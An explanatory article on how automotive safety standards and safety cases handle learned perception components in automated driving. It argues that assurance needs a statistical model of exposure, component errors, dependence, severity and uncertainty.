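# Statistical Models as a Requirement for Assuring Learned Components in Automated Driving

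## What does a safety case for a car expect of its components?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without relying on a human to supervise. Examples include the system that drives a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat, and a motorway system that lets drivers look away from the road until it prompts them to take over. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do not qualify, even in combination, because the driver still has to watch the road. On the industry's usual scale of driving automation, published by the engineering society SAE International, systems at Level 3 and above are ADSs.

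Car makers have an established method for arguing that an electronic system is safe. They write down what each part must do, then show that each part does it. This method is hard to apply to an automated driving system (ADS) because many of its parts are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody has a complete written specification for these components, and they err at some rate. One proposed remedy is to describe the whole system in probabilities, including what it will meet on the road, how often its parts err, how those errors combine and what harm follows. Whether assurance needs such a description depends first on what the established method requires of a component.

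### From sensor to brake

Engineers commonly divide an ADS into five stages. Sensing collects measurements from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception uses those measurements to identify and locate features of the surroundings, such as cyclists and lane edges. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the camera records pixels, perception labels them as a person, prediction extends the person's path into the lane, planning selects a stop and control applies the brakes.

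Learned components are most common in perception. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, divides perception into two levels. Low-level perception extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception recognises objects and interprets the scene. The division is loose, since the study also places the detection of vehicles and pedestrians at the low level. Convolutional neural networks, which learn image filters from examples, do much of this work. Prediction is usually learned too. Planning often mixes learned and hand-written parts, while control mostly remains conventional software. Some newer designs merge several stages into one trained network.

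### The claim and its two blanks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, describes the usual ways to set one out. In Goal Structuring Notation, engineers draw the top claim as a goal, break it into sub-goals and attach evidence to the lowest ones. Chen and colleagues caution that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram after they have made the decisions. A newer method, Assurance 2.0, adds "defeaters", which are written reasons why the argument might be wrong. The team must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

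The top claim contains two terms that must be defined before any evidence can count. "A given environment" must be specified as an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road, traffic and weather conditions in which the system is designed to work. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving feature limited to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. The ODD narrows what the safety case has to cover, but the system must also detect when the car is outside it. In their example, the safety case relies on low-level perception, a learned component, to help detect this. If that component misclassifies poor lane markings as good, the feature switches on where it should not.

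"Acceptably safe" needs a risk acceptance criterion: the level of remaining risk, stated in advance, that the system must not exceed. It might be a ceiling on injury crashes per million kilometres. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles from which developers derive such criteria:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", asks that the new system be no worse overall than the one it replaces.
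- Positive risk balance asks that the safety benefits outweigh the new risks.
- ALARP asks developers to push risk "as low as reasonably practicable".
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

They present the four together as ensuring that the remaining risk is no greater than that of a competent human driver or an incumbent system. That seems to overstate what ALARP ensures, since it involves no comparison with a driver and does not set a number on its own. Developers then have to break down the overall criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario, which they can check in simulation, on a track or on the road.

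### One braking requirement, followed down the V

Engineers draw the development process between the top claim and the evidence as a letter V. The left arm runs down from hazards (potential sources of harm) to safety goals, then to system requirements, and then to requirements on single components. The code is at the bottom. The tests run up the right arm, and each level of tests checks the requirements at the same height on the left. Traceability means that every requirement is linked to the goal it serves and to the tests that check it, so engineers can see which requirements lack a test.

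Suppose the car fails to slow down when the planner requests braking. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, has analysts rate such a hazard on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues set out in full. Severity is S3 because survival is uncertain, exposure is E4 because the car often brakes in traffic, and controllability is C3 because no driver is watching. These ratings give ASIL D, the strictest of the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (A to D). Removing the driver therefore raises the demands on the brake software, even if the software itself is unchanged. With an attentive driver who could normally cope (C2), the same fault would rate only ASIL C, and with one who could cope easily (C1), ASIL B.

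The chain below is an invented example, and so are its numbers.

| Level | What engineers write | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal (ASIL D) | The car shall deliver the braking that the planner requests | Track tests, with the main brake channel working and with it disabled |
| System requirement | If the main channel fails, the backup shall take over within 100 milliseconds | Bench tests on real control units, in which engineers cut the main channel |
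| Software requirement | If no valid request message arrives for 30 milliseconds, the program shall alert the backup | Tests with gaps of 29, 30 and 31 milliseconds, and with corrupted messages |
| Code | A timer and a comparison | Line-by-line review against the requirement |

A reviewer can check every link here. The software requirement specifies the right answer for every possible gap between messages, and the reviewer can point to the lines that implement it. Because the code does the same thing for every gap below the threshold, a few tests on either side of the threshold are enough to verify the code. A failed test reveals a bug, which a programmer fixes. The safety case doesn't need an estimate of how often the timer gets its answer wrong.

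Tests can be this few because they are only part of the argument. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) draws on the safety engineer Philip Koopman's point that rigorous engineering gives the assessor a strong Bayesian prior that the system is safe before testing begins. The tests then confirm or refute it. The older method uses probability mainly for hardware. ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures, such as a chip that fails in service, and treats software faults as systematic, to be prevented or found and removed.

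### Four standards and their borders

**ISO 26262** (second edition, 2018) covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It is built around a V-shaped life cycle, and Chen and colleagues trace it to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make the system depart from it. It therefore covers a camera with a broken wire, but not a fault-free camera whose software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

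ISO 21448, the 2022 document just quoted, covers that second case, functional insufficiencies. These are limitations in performance or specification that can cause hazardous behaviour when nothing is broken. ISO names machine learning as an area where such limitations matter, and the standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. It applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, but not to established functions such as airbags, for which trusted methods already exist. The first edition remains current, though ISO lists it for revision and has registered a second edition as a project.

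ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. When Abbaspour and colleagues analysed unintended activation of the hands-off driving feature under ISO 26262, they rated the safety goal "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary quality processes suffice. Their ISO 21448 analysis found potential injuries severe enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. They then assumed, rather than measured, that this risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. Their analysis therefore supports their point that a QM rating does not show that a learned component is safe, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

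**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because the applications vary so much and the technology moves so fast. The document instead offers principles for building a project-specific assurance argument. It does not cover hazard analysis, which is done at the level of the whole vehicle. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned series of full standards.

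**UL 4600** is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including cars. The American standards body UL Standards & Engagement published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard lists topics, hazards and common mistakes that a safety case must address. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold. Developers can choose their own design methods, but they must also set their own risk acceptance criterion, because UL 4600 gives no number for acceptable risk.

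### An AI model, by ISO's definition

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the parts of a car that meet its definition of an AI model. As Nolte and colleagues report, such a model is a construct of logical or arithmetical operations that produces an inference or prediction from input data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They prefer this to the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which is so broad that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules might qualify. On their reading, the ISO definition covers everything that learns from data, along with some older expert systems that draw logical inferences from a knowledge base. It excludes programs that only follow pre-defined rules, so it covers the pedestrian detector but not the brake timer.

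The left arm of the V is a series of human descriptions, each more detailed than the last, ending with the code. A trained network has no such final description. Training sets its parameters, of which there may be millions or more, and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. The tests on the right arm also provide weaker evidence. Nolte and colleagues note that a slight change in the input can change such a model's output significantly, so a correct output for one image does not show that the output for a nearly identical image will be correct, whereas a test at 29 milliseconds does support a conclusion about 28. They also warn against blaming learning alone, since a hand-coded ADS would also meet situations on the open road that its developers never foresaw.

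The definition concerns where a component's behaviour comes from, so a learned component can still have a precise requirement, and some do. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied a network that estimates the charge left in a car battery. The right answer is a physical quantity, and the designers can add a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that blocks the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger. The safety requirements can then move to the monitor, which engineers can develop by established methods. Skoglund and colleagues add that the network keeps a share of the responsibility unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode. A pedestrian detector is much harder to protect this way, because a monitor that could detect whether a person was in the road would itself be a perception system. Written requirements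 for such a component also stay incomplete, which is a separate problem.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers cases where a learned component cannot meet the requirements it receives. Skoglund and colleagues give three possible reasons: suitable data are hard to find, the model generalises poorly to new conditions, or the evidence is too limited to support confidence. The vehicle's designers may then restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or adjust the requirement. This last option differs from the brake timer example, where the programmer changes the code until it fits the requirement. Whoever relaxes a requirement needs to know how much risk that adds to the vehicle, but Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific method for determining this.

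## Why can rules not fully specify what a learned component should do?

A pedestrian detector receives a grid of brightness and colour values from a camera and has to determine whether it contains a pedestrian. A programmer could start with rules about height and outline, then add cases for umbrellas, prams, people bending to tie a shoe and people half hidden behind a van, but would never finish. Developers therefore train a network on examples. Even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, an engineer would still have to work out how good the detector must be for the car to be safe. The resulting requirement might also be one that no detector can meet every time. These are separate problems, and better rules help with some more than others.

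### Labelled images in place of a rule

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, call the training data an "implicit specification" of the perception component. Informally, the component should detect everything that affects the car's control decisions and nothing else, but they see no clear way to write this requirement in a formal language. Learned controllers are easier to specify because engineers can usually state the properties they want mathematically.

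*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a perception task as a function T that assigns the correct output to every input, and the component as a second function C that should approximate T. A misperception occurs on any input x for which C(x) differs from T(x). This definition is exact, but nobody can write T out. The brake timer's requirement covered every possible input, whereas the developers of a pedestrian detector know T only for the images that people have labelled.

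Labelled examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose every pedestrian in a training set is on a pavement or a crossing. The labels then fit the rules "person" and "person on a pavement or crossing" equally well, and two networks with perfect scores on those images could classify a person in the middle of a dark road differently. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) links this kind of mismatch between intention and implementation to "underspecification". It also describes the lack of an explicit specification as an advantage of these networks, because developers can use them on problems that nobody can specify in detail.

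The list of things to detect is also open-ended. Marko and colleagues observe that developers tend to compile it by example (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs) and cannot easily tell when it is complete. The world also changes after the data is labelled. The whitepaper gives pedestrians wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic as a possible reason for retraining. Finally, an ordinary label records what is in the image but not the harm that missing it would cause. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away.

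The people who label the images follow written instructions, so the problem of definition recurs in those instructions. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. The participants included annotation, perception and quality experts, machine-learning engineers, data engineers and academic researchers. The 19 interviews took place between September 2024 and February 2025, and most lasted two hours. The research team sorted the transcripts into themes, and two members checked the coding independently.

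Some of the difficulties participants described were basic. Teams were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators interpreted an instruction to mark "only visible parts" of an object in different ways, and supervisors sometimes changed a label because they read the instruction differently. One data scientist said that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every detail. A quality expert with 18 years' experience thought requirements could not be unambiguous because images themselves are ambiguous. Where teams halved manual review to save money, misclassifications got through in the unchecked data.

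According to Saeeda and colleagues, vague instructions lead to inconsistent labels, which lead to worse models. The practitioners they interviewed believe this and can give examples, but the study did not measure any model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Tools for writing better instructions are at an early stage. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) reports that there are still no specific mechanisms for defining annotation requirements, although researchers have catalogued 18 recurring annotation errors.

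### From a crash rate to a detection rate

How good the detector needs to be depends on the goals for the whole vehicle, so better labels would not settle it, and those goals are themselves incomplete. *Safe AI* (2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the functionality that people intend and what they specify. It names three causes: an unpredictable operating environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer to the machine of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. A human driver told to "let the ambulance through" knows when it is reasonable to mount a kerb, but an engineer would have to spell that out for an automated vehicle.

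*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds gaps in the rules for vehicles already on American roads, some of which have got stuck in unfinished concrete or failed to make way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually close such a gap by adding a function or an operating mode. The survey argues that these additions will never cover every situation, because rare situations form a long tail with no known end.

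Even a clear vehicle-level goal is hard to convert into a requirement on one component. Salay and colleagues take two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. The first is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The second is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the second claim relates to the first.

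A hypothetical example shows why it is difficult to connect driving rules to perception requirements. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses a red light in 13 out of 100 images. If the misses are scattered, the software can fill the gaps using neighbouring images. If they are consecutive, the detector misses the light for 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. The detection rate is 87% in both cases. Salay and colleagues therefore define hazardous patterns of misperception, each tied to a driving situation, such as a run of missed detections while the car waits to turn left across traffic. They also discuss a case in which other researchers turned "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" into a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. They find the example compelling, but say it offers no general method for deriving perception requirements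 from driving rules.

Engineers in the industry report much the same trouble. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews of 90 to 120 minutes with 19 participants between December 2021 and April 2022. The group included product owners, system architects, a requirements engineer, machine-learning engineers, data scientists, a test engineer, a compliance officer and a system safety engineer. They came from five companies, which a companion paper on the same interviews, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), describes as three car or truck makers, a supplier and an annotation firm. The researchers coded the transcripts in teams and discussed the results with practitioners at a workshop.

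Breaking down requirements came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants spoke about it. One described a fairly traditional process, which starts from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and divides it among the parts of the architecture. Another said his team would not start that way, because it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". A third said the classic methods still work for conventional parts of the system but are hard to follow for the driving software. Habibullah and colleagues reach a similar view, that traditional breakdown works up to a point and becomes particularly difficult at the learned components.

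Turning requirements for a function into requirements for its data is harder still. One participant could work out roughly what accuracy a function needs, but could not say how precise the annotation must be without knowing how the developers' software would use it. He thought things easily get lost over so many translations. Another asked whether a detector that finds every pedestrian would be good enough if half of its detections were false. A third wondered how anyone could show that a dataset contained a wide enough variety of children. Heyn and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of measures for data quality, particularly for how varied a dataset is. Companies often develop data specifications with their suppliers by trial and error.

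The studies by Habibullah and Saeeda are not fully independent, since they share two authors, Eric Knauss and Jennifer Horkoff. Habibullah's team also recruited partly through its own contacts in the Swedish car industry. Still, the two rounds of interviews began almost three years apart, and interviewees in both made much the same complaints about edge cases and annotation.

### The pedestrian at 50 metres

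Suppose the engineers solve these problems and write a precise requirement. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system, gives an example. The system must detect any pedestrian up to 50 m away and estimate how far ahead that person is to within 1 m. A tester can check this. If the pedestrian is 40 m ahead and the system reports 40.6 m, it passes. If it reports 41.5 m, or reports nobody, it fails.

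According to Werling and colleagues, current perception systems cannot meet this requirement with "probability 1". Intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers can reduce their number, but can never be certain that the system will handle a new combination of light, weather, clothing and background. ISO 26262 calls for developers to resolve every software error that testing reveals. For the detector, that process never ends, so the developers have to decide at some point whether the remaining violations are acceptable.

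They could relax the requirement to 45 m and 2 m, which would reduce violations but not eliminate them. They could instead require success in 99.9% of cases. That might be achievable, but they would also have to specify which cases. A detector could reach 99.9% over a year of mostly daytime driving and still do badly on wet nights.

BMW's method is to keep the requirement and describe the departures from it as random variables. In another example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the variable for each sensor channel is the distance at which it locates that vehicle accurately enough. Werling and colleagues deliberately avoid reducing this distance to pass or fail. A car travelling at 60 km/h, the top speed of the BMW system, needs about 31 m to stop, assuming a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s² (these two values are illustrative). If the requirement were detection at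 50 m, a count of violations would treat detection at 45 m and at 25 m alike, although the first would do no harm and the second would lead to a collision at about 32 km/h, which is bad but much less severe than one at 60 km/h.

Sometimes the obstacle is the data. Two of Habibullah's interviewees said clients send clear, well-written requirements that turn out to be impossible to meet. One of them, who dealt with annotation requests, found this out only when the team began looking at the client's data.

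### Where exact rules work

Rules work much better once the software has a list of objects with positions and speeds. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. It aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot avoid another driver who steers into it.

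*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) presents each RSS rule as a pair: a condition that the car must maintain, and a "proper response" that it must carry out when the condition is about to fail. For one car following another in a lane, the condition is a minimum distance. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, here with simpler symbols:

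d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The rear car has speed v and the front car has speed u. The rear car's response time is ρ, and in the worst case it accelerates at a throughout that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

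If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. These input values are illustrative, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle the real ones.

The rule is precise enough for mathematicians to prove results about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out safety theorems for cars moving in the same direction and for cars moving towards each other. Such proofs depend on their assumptions. The example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* covers two vehicles in a single lane and restricts the scenario with an assumption nicknamed "no comet".

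Researchers have formalised traffic law in a similar way. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. They translate rules for dual carriageways into Linear Temporal Logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A made-up rule in this form is "always, if the car begins to overtake, it stays in the left lane until it has passed the other vehicle". A program can check such a formula against a sequence of recorded states, and Esterle and colleagues tried their rules on a public dataset. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites comparable work on interstates and intersections.

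### A correct rule on a false picture

Both kinds of rule take the perceived scene as their input. In the earlier example, the two cars are 57 m apart. If the perception software reports that the front car is doing 20 m/s, the required gap is 56.5 m and the check passes. But if the front car is actually doing 15 m/s, the formula requires 67.4 m, so the car behind is more than 10 m too close even though its software has applied the rule correctly. If perception misses the front car altogether, the software has no distance to check. The same problem arises with a traffic rule when perception places a lorry in the wrong lane and the software therefore finds the rule satisfied while the car is breaking it.

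Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed RSS, present it as a model of "nominal" safety, which concerns driving decisions on the assumption that hardware and software work without error. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) places the most common formal specifications, the absence of collisions and safe separation between vehicles, in the same category. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues borrow from learning theory the idea of a "probably approximately correct" measurement, and rely on redundant sensor systems to make dangerous errors rare enough. They use probability here even though they proposed RSS partly because they distrusted statistical arguments about driving decisions.

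A safety margin can absorb some errors. In the BMW example, each sensor channel checks a speed-dependent distance that includes an allowance for perception errors, control errors and delays. Werling and colleagues treat these checks as simple enough to work exactly as specified, and attribute the main uncertainty to the tracking software that supplies their input. An extra 11 m would have covered the speed error above. But choosing the margin requires knowing how often errors of each size occur, which a perception error model describes. A margin also can't compensate for a vehicle that is missing from the list.

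### What hand-written software would share

Much of this also applies to hand-written software, as Nolte and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. A car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out from between two of them. They trace the hazard to the specification, which did not state that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. A hand-written planner built to that specification would create the same hazard.

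The remedy Nolte and colleagues propose also starts with the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers first require the car to respond to road users it cannot yet see, then work out what this means for each component. For a learned component, one result is a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. This links the dataset to a vehicle-level goal, but it does not specify how many such areas the data should contain or how accurate the labels must be. The researchers call for further work on turning system-level safety measures into performance measures for AI components.

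Careful analysis can narrow the semantic gap but cannot close it completely in an open world, whatever technology the developers use. Conventional components also face the unachievable requirement, since a program that filters radar signals will miss some objects. Werling and colleagues found that their statistical methods largely apply to both kinds of component, though learned ones need extra care over problems such as overfitting, where a network matches its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

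The implicit specification, and the way training turns it into behavior, seem specific to learned components. If a programmer decides that a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, the decision is in the code, where a reviewer can find it and object. In a trained detector, the same decision depends on many people's labels and on the training process. Reviewers can inspect the dataset's labels, class balance and coverage of the operating conditions, but they cannot tell from the dataset what the network will output for a new image. Correcting the labels and retraining may also change the network's output on unrelated images, so the developers have to measure its errors again.

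## What must a statistical model of the system describe, and why would assurance need one?

The argument that nobody can call a learned component safe without a statistical model, a description of the whole system in probabilities, has four steps:

1. A safety case has to show that the remaining risk is below the risk acceptance criterion.
2. A learned component will sometimes violate its requirement.
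3. The safety case therefore cannot claim that the component never errs. It has to claim something about how often.
4. "How often" has no value until someone specifies which situations the car meets, in what proportions, and how failures arise in them.

None of these steps holds without exception, and the exceptions limit how far the conclusion reaches.

### From remaining risk to a frequency

A safety case clearly must bound the risk when the acceptance criterion is a number or a comparison with another system's record. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a theoretical paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Burton and Herd (2023) note that developers can express the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 as accident rates. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets no number, so opponents could argue that a safety case based on it doesn't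 need to bound the risk.

The claim that learned components will err is empirical, and for perception BMW's experience with its 50 m pedestrian requirement supports it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) contrast learned models with conventional safety-critical software, where assessors can work with the idea of "possible perfection", a chance that the program contains no faults at all. They argue that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real-world task seems unlikely. That judgement is about typical models and may not apply to simple ones. Burton and Herd cite a learned chassis-control function for which the simplicity of the task and of the learning method allowed a convincing safety argument.

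A safety case could also avoid frequencies by showing that the component's errors never make the vehicle act unsafely. *Safe AI* describes a design in which a simple monitor switches to a conventional control channel whenever the learned channel proposes an unsafe action. Like the safety cage around the battery network, this design offers little protection against a missed pedestrian. A proof that the network never errs would also make frequencies unnecessary. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that such a network would have to withstand every possible perturbation of every input, which is very rarely achievable. They consider a violation probability below a required threshold good enough, because some risk is acceptable in every practical application.

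### The probability of failure per scenario

To put a value on "how often", an assessor needs an operational profile: the probability distribution over the situations the system will meet within its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from software reliability engineering, where testers draw test cases in the proportions in which users are expected to produce them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply it to driving. Their measure is the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

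pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx, over all x in D

- x is a concrete scenario, with a value for every parameter. An example is a car travelling at 40 km/h in light rain when a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead.
- D is the space of all such scenarios within the ODD.
- I(x) equals 1 if scenario x causes a failure and 0 if it does not.
- Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives the relative likelihood of x in service.

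The integral therefore adds up the probability of exactly those scenarios in which the car fails. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, which could be a crash, a near miss or a human taking over. Bensalem and colleagues write the equivalent sum for a single classifier and identify it with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the older standard IEC 61508. The metric is thus an existing one carried over to new components. (The papers by Bensalem, Dong and Zhao have an author in common, Xingyu Zhao, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated groups would be.)

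The formula assumes that x determines the outcome. In practice, camera noise might make the car fail in one scenario but not in another with identical parameters. I(x) then has to become the probability of failure given x, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

The result also depends on where one scenario ends and the next begins. A car with a pfs of 1 in 100,000 that meets two scenarios per kilometre fails about once in 50,000 km. If it met four per kilometre, it would fail about once in 25,000 km. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish a probability, which cannot exceed 1, from a rate such as failures per kilometre, which has no upper limit. They leave open whether a whole trip would be a better unit than a scenario.

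An ODD specifies the conditions the car may drive in but not how often they occur, so it does not supply Op(x). Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile whose distribution nobody has defined. Two taxi firms could run the same car within the same ODD, one mainly on weekday mornings in the suburbs and the other on weekend nights in a city centre. They would have different profiles and probably different values of pfs. Profiles also change over time, as new roads and roadworks appear. The car's own driving can change its profile too, because a car that leaves long gaps gives other drivers more room to cut in.

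### The same network with more night driving

When an assessor divides the scenarios into classes, the integral becomes a sum of each class's failure probability multiplied by its share of the scenarios. If a hypothetical car fails in 10⁻⁶ of daytime scenarios and 10⁻⁴ of night scenarios, its overall failure probability is 10⁻⁶ times the daytime share plus 10⁻⁴ times the night share.

| Share of scenarios at night | From day | From night | pfs |
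|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30% | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.07 × 10⁻⁵ |

The failure probability nearly triples even though the network is unchanged. If the acceptance criterion were 2 × 10⁻⁵, the car would meet it in the first service but not in the second, and it would stop meeting it at about 19% night driving. The profile also affects which improvements engineers should prioritize. In the 10% service, a tenfold improvement by day would lower the pfs by only 7%, whereas halving the failures at night would lower it by 46%.

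Test results mislead in the same way if the test set has the wrong mix of scenarios. Burton and Herd define an estimated failure rate as the share of tested samples that fail, and note that this treats all inputs as equally likely. With the figures above, a test set with half its scenarios at night would give an estimate of 5.05 × 10⁻⁵, almost five times the true value for the service that does 10% of its driving at night. A test set with 2% at night would give about 3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a quarter of the true value. A tester can correct this by reweighting the results, but only with a good estimate of how much night driving the service will do.

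### What else the model has to contain

Exposure to day and night is one part of the description. A full model needs five.

| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How often each situation occurs | The share of scenarios with a pedestrian near the lane on a wet night |
| Errors given the conditions | How often, and how badly, each component errs in each situation | The distance at which the detector first reports that pedestrian |
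| Dependence | How errors coincide across components and over time | Whether the camera and the radar miss the same pedestrian |
| Severity | The harm that follows a failure | The speed at impact |
| Uncertainty | How far each of the other figures could be wrong | A failure probability at night somewhere between 0.5 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A statistical model of the system must describe errors and failures separately. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) define an error as the difference between a component's output and the required output, and count it as a failure only if it meets a further condition, such as exceeding a bound. For example, reporting a pedestrian 40 cm from their true position is an error but not necessarily a failure.

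Dependence between failures can change the estimated rate of joint failure by orders of magnitude. If two sensor channels each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if every miss happens in heavy rain, which affects 1% of encounters, each channel misses 10% of pedestrians in the rain, and both miss the same pedestrian in about 1 encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Failures can also cluster in time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual statistical models assume independent events and a constant failure probability, and that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. They still regard the models as useful approximations.

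The pfs formula does not account for severity. It counts a scraped bumper the same as a fatal collision unless the assessor calculates a separate value for each kind of failure. Replacing I(x) with the expected harm in scenario x would turn the failure probability into an expected harm per scenario.

### Chance and ignorance

Such a model has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world. Even someone who knew that the failure rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 could not know whether the next night scenario would be a failure. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

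Bensalem and colleagues locate both kinds in a classifier by splitting its expected error into three parts:

- The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture. Better training reduces it.
- The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. A better architecture reduces it.
- The Bayes error is what remains even for the best possible classifier, because the right answer is itself ambiguous. One person may label a dark shape as a pedestrian and another as a bush.

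They attribute the estimation and approximation errors to epistemic uncertainty and the Bayes error to aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed. Training cannot remove the Bayes error, but they note that better data collection can reduce it. For example, a thermal camera might well show whether the dark shape is a person.

A safety case has to distinguish the two because they can produce the same average. Suppose one assessor is sure that the pfs is 10⁻⁵, while another thinks it is 10⁻⁶ with 90% probability and 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 10% probability, which also averages 10⁻⁵. Both would assign the same probability of failure to the next scenario. But the second assessor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that every car in the fleet fails about nine times as often as the average, and a regulator would want to know that before release.

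Asaadi and colleagues include this in their definition of assurance. In their example, a network with more than two million parameters uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing drone's nose wheel is from the runway centreline. One of their measures is the probability that the drone stays within the permitted distance of that line. They report this probability with its uncertainty, which shows how much confidence the evidence justifies.

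### Burton and Herd's account of uncertainty

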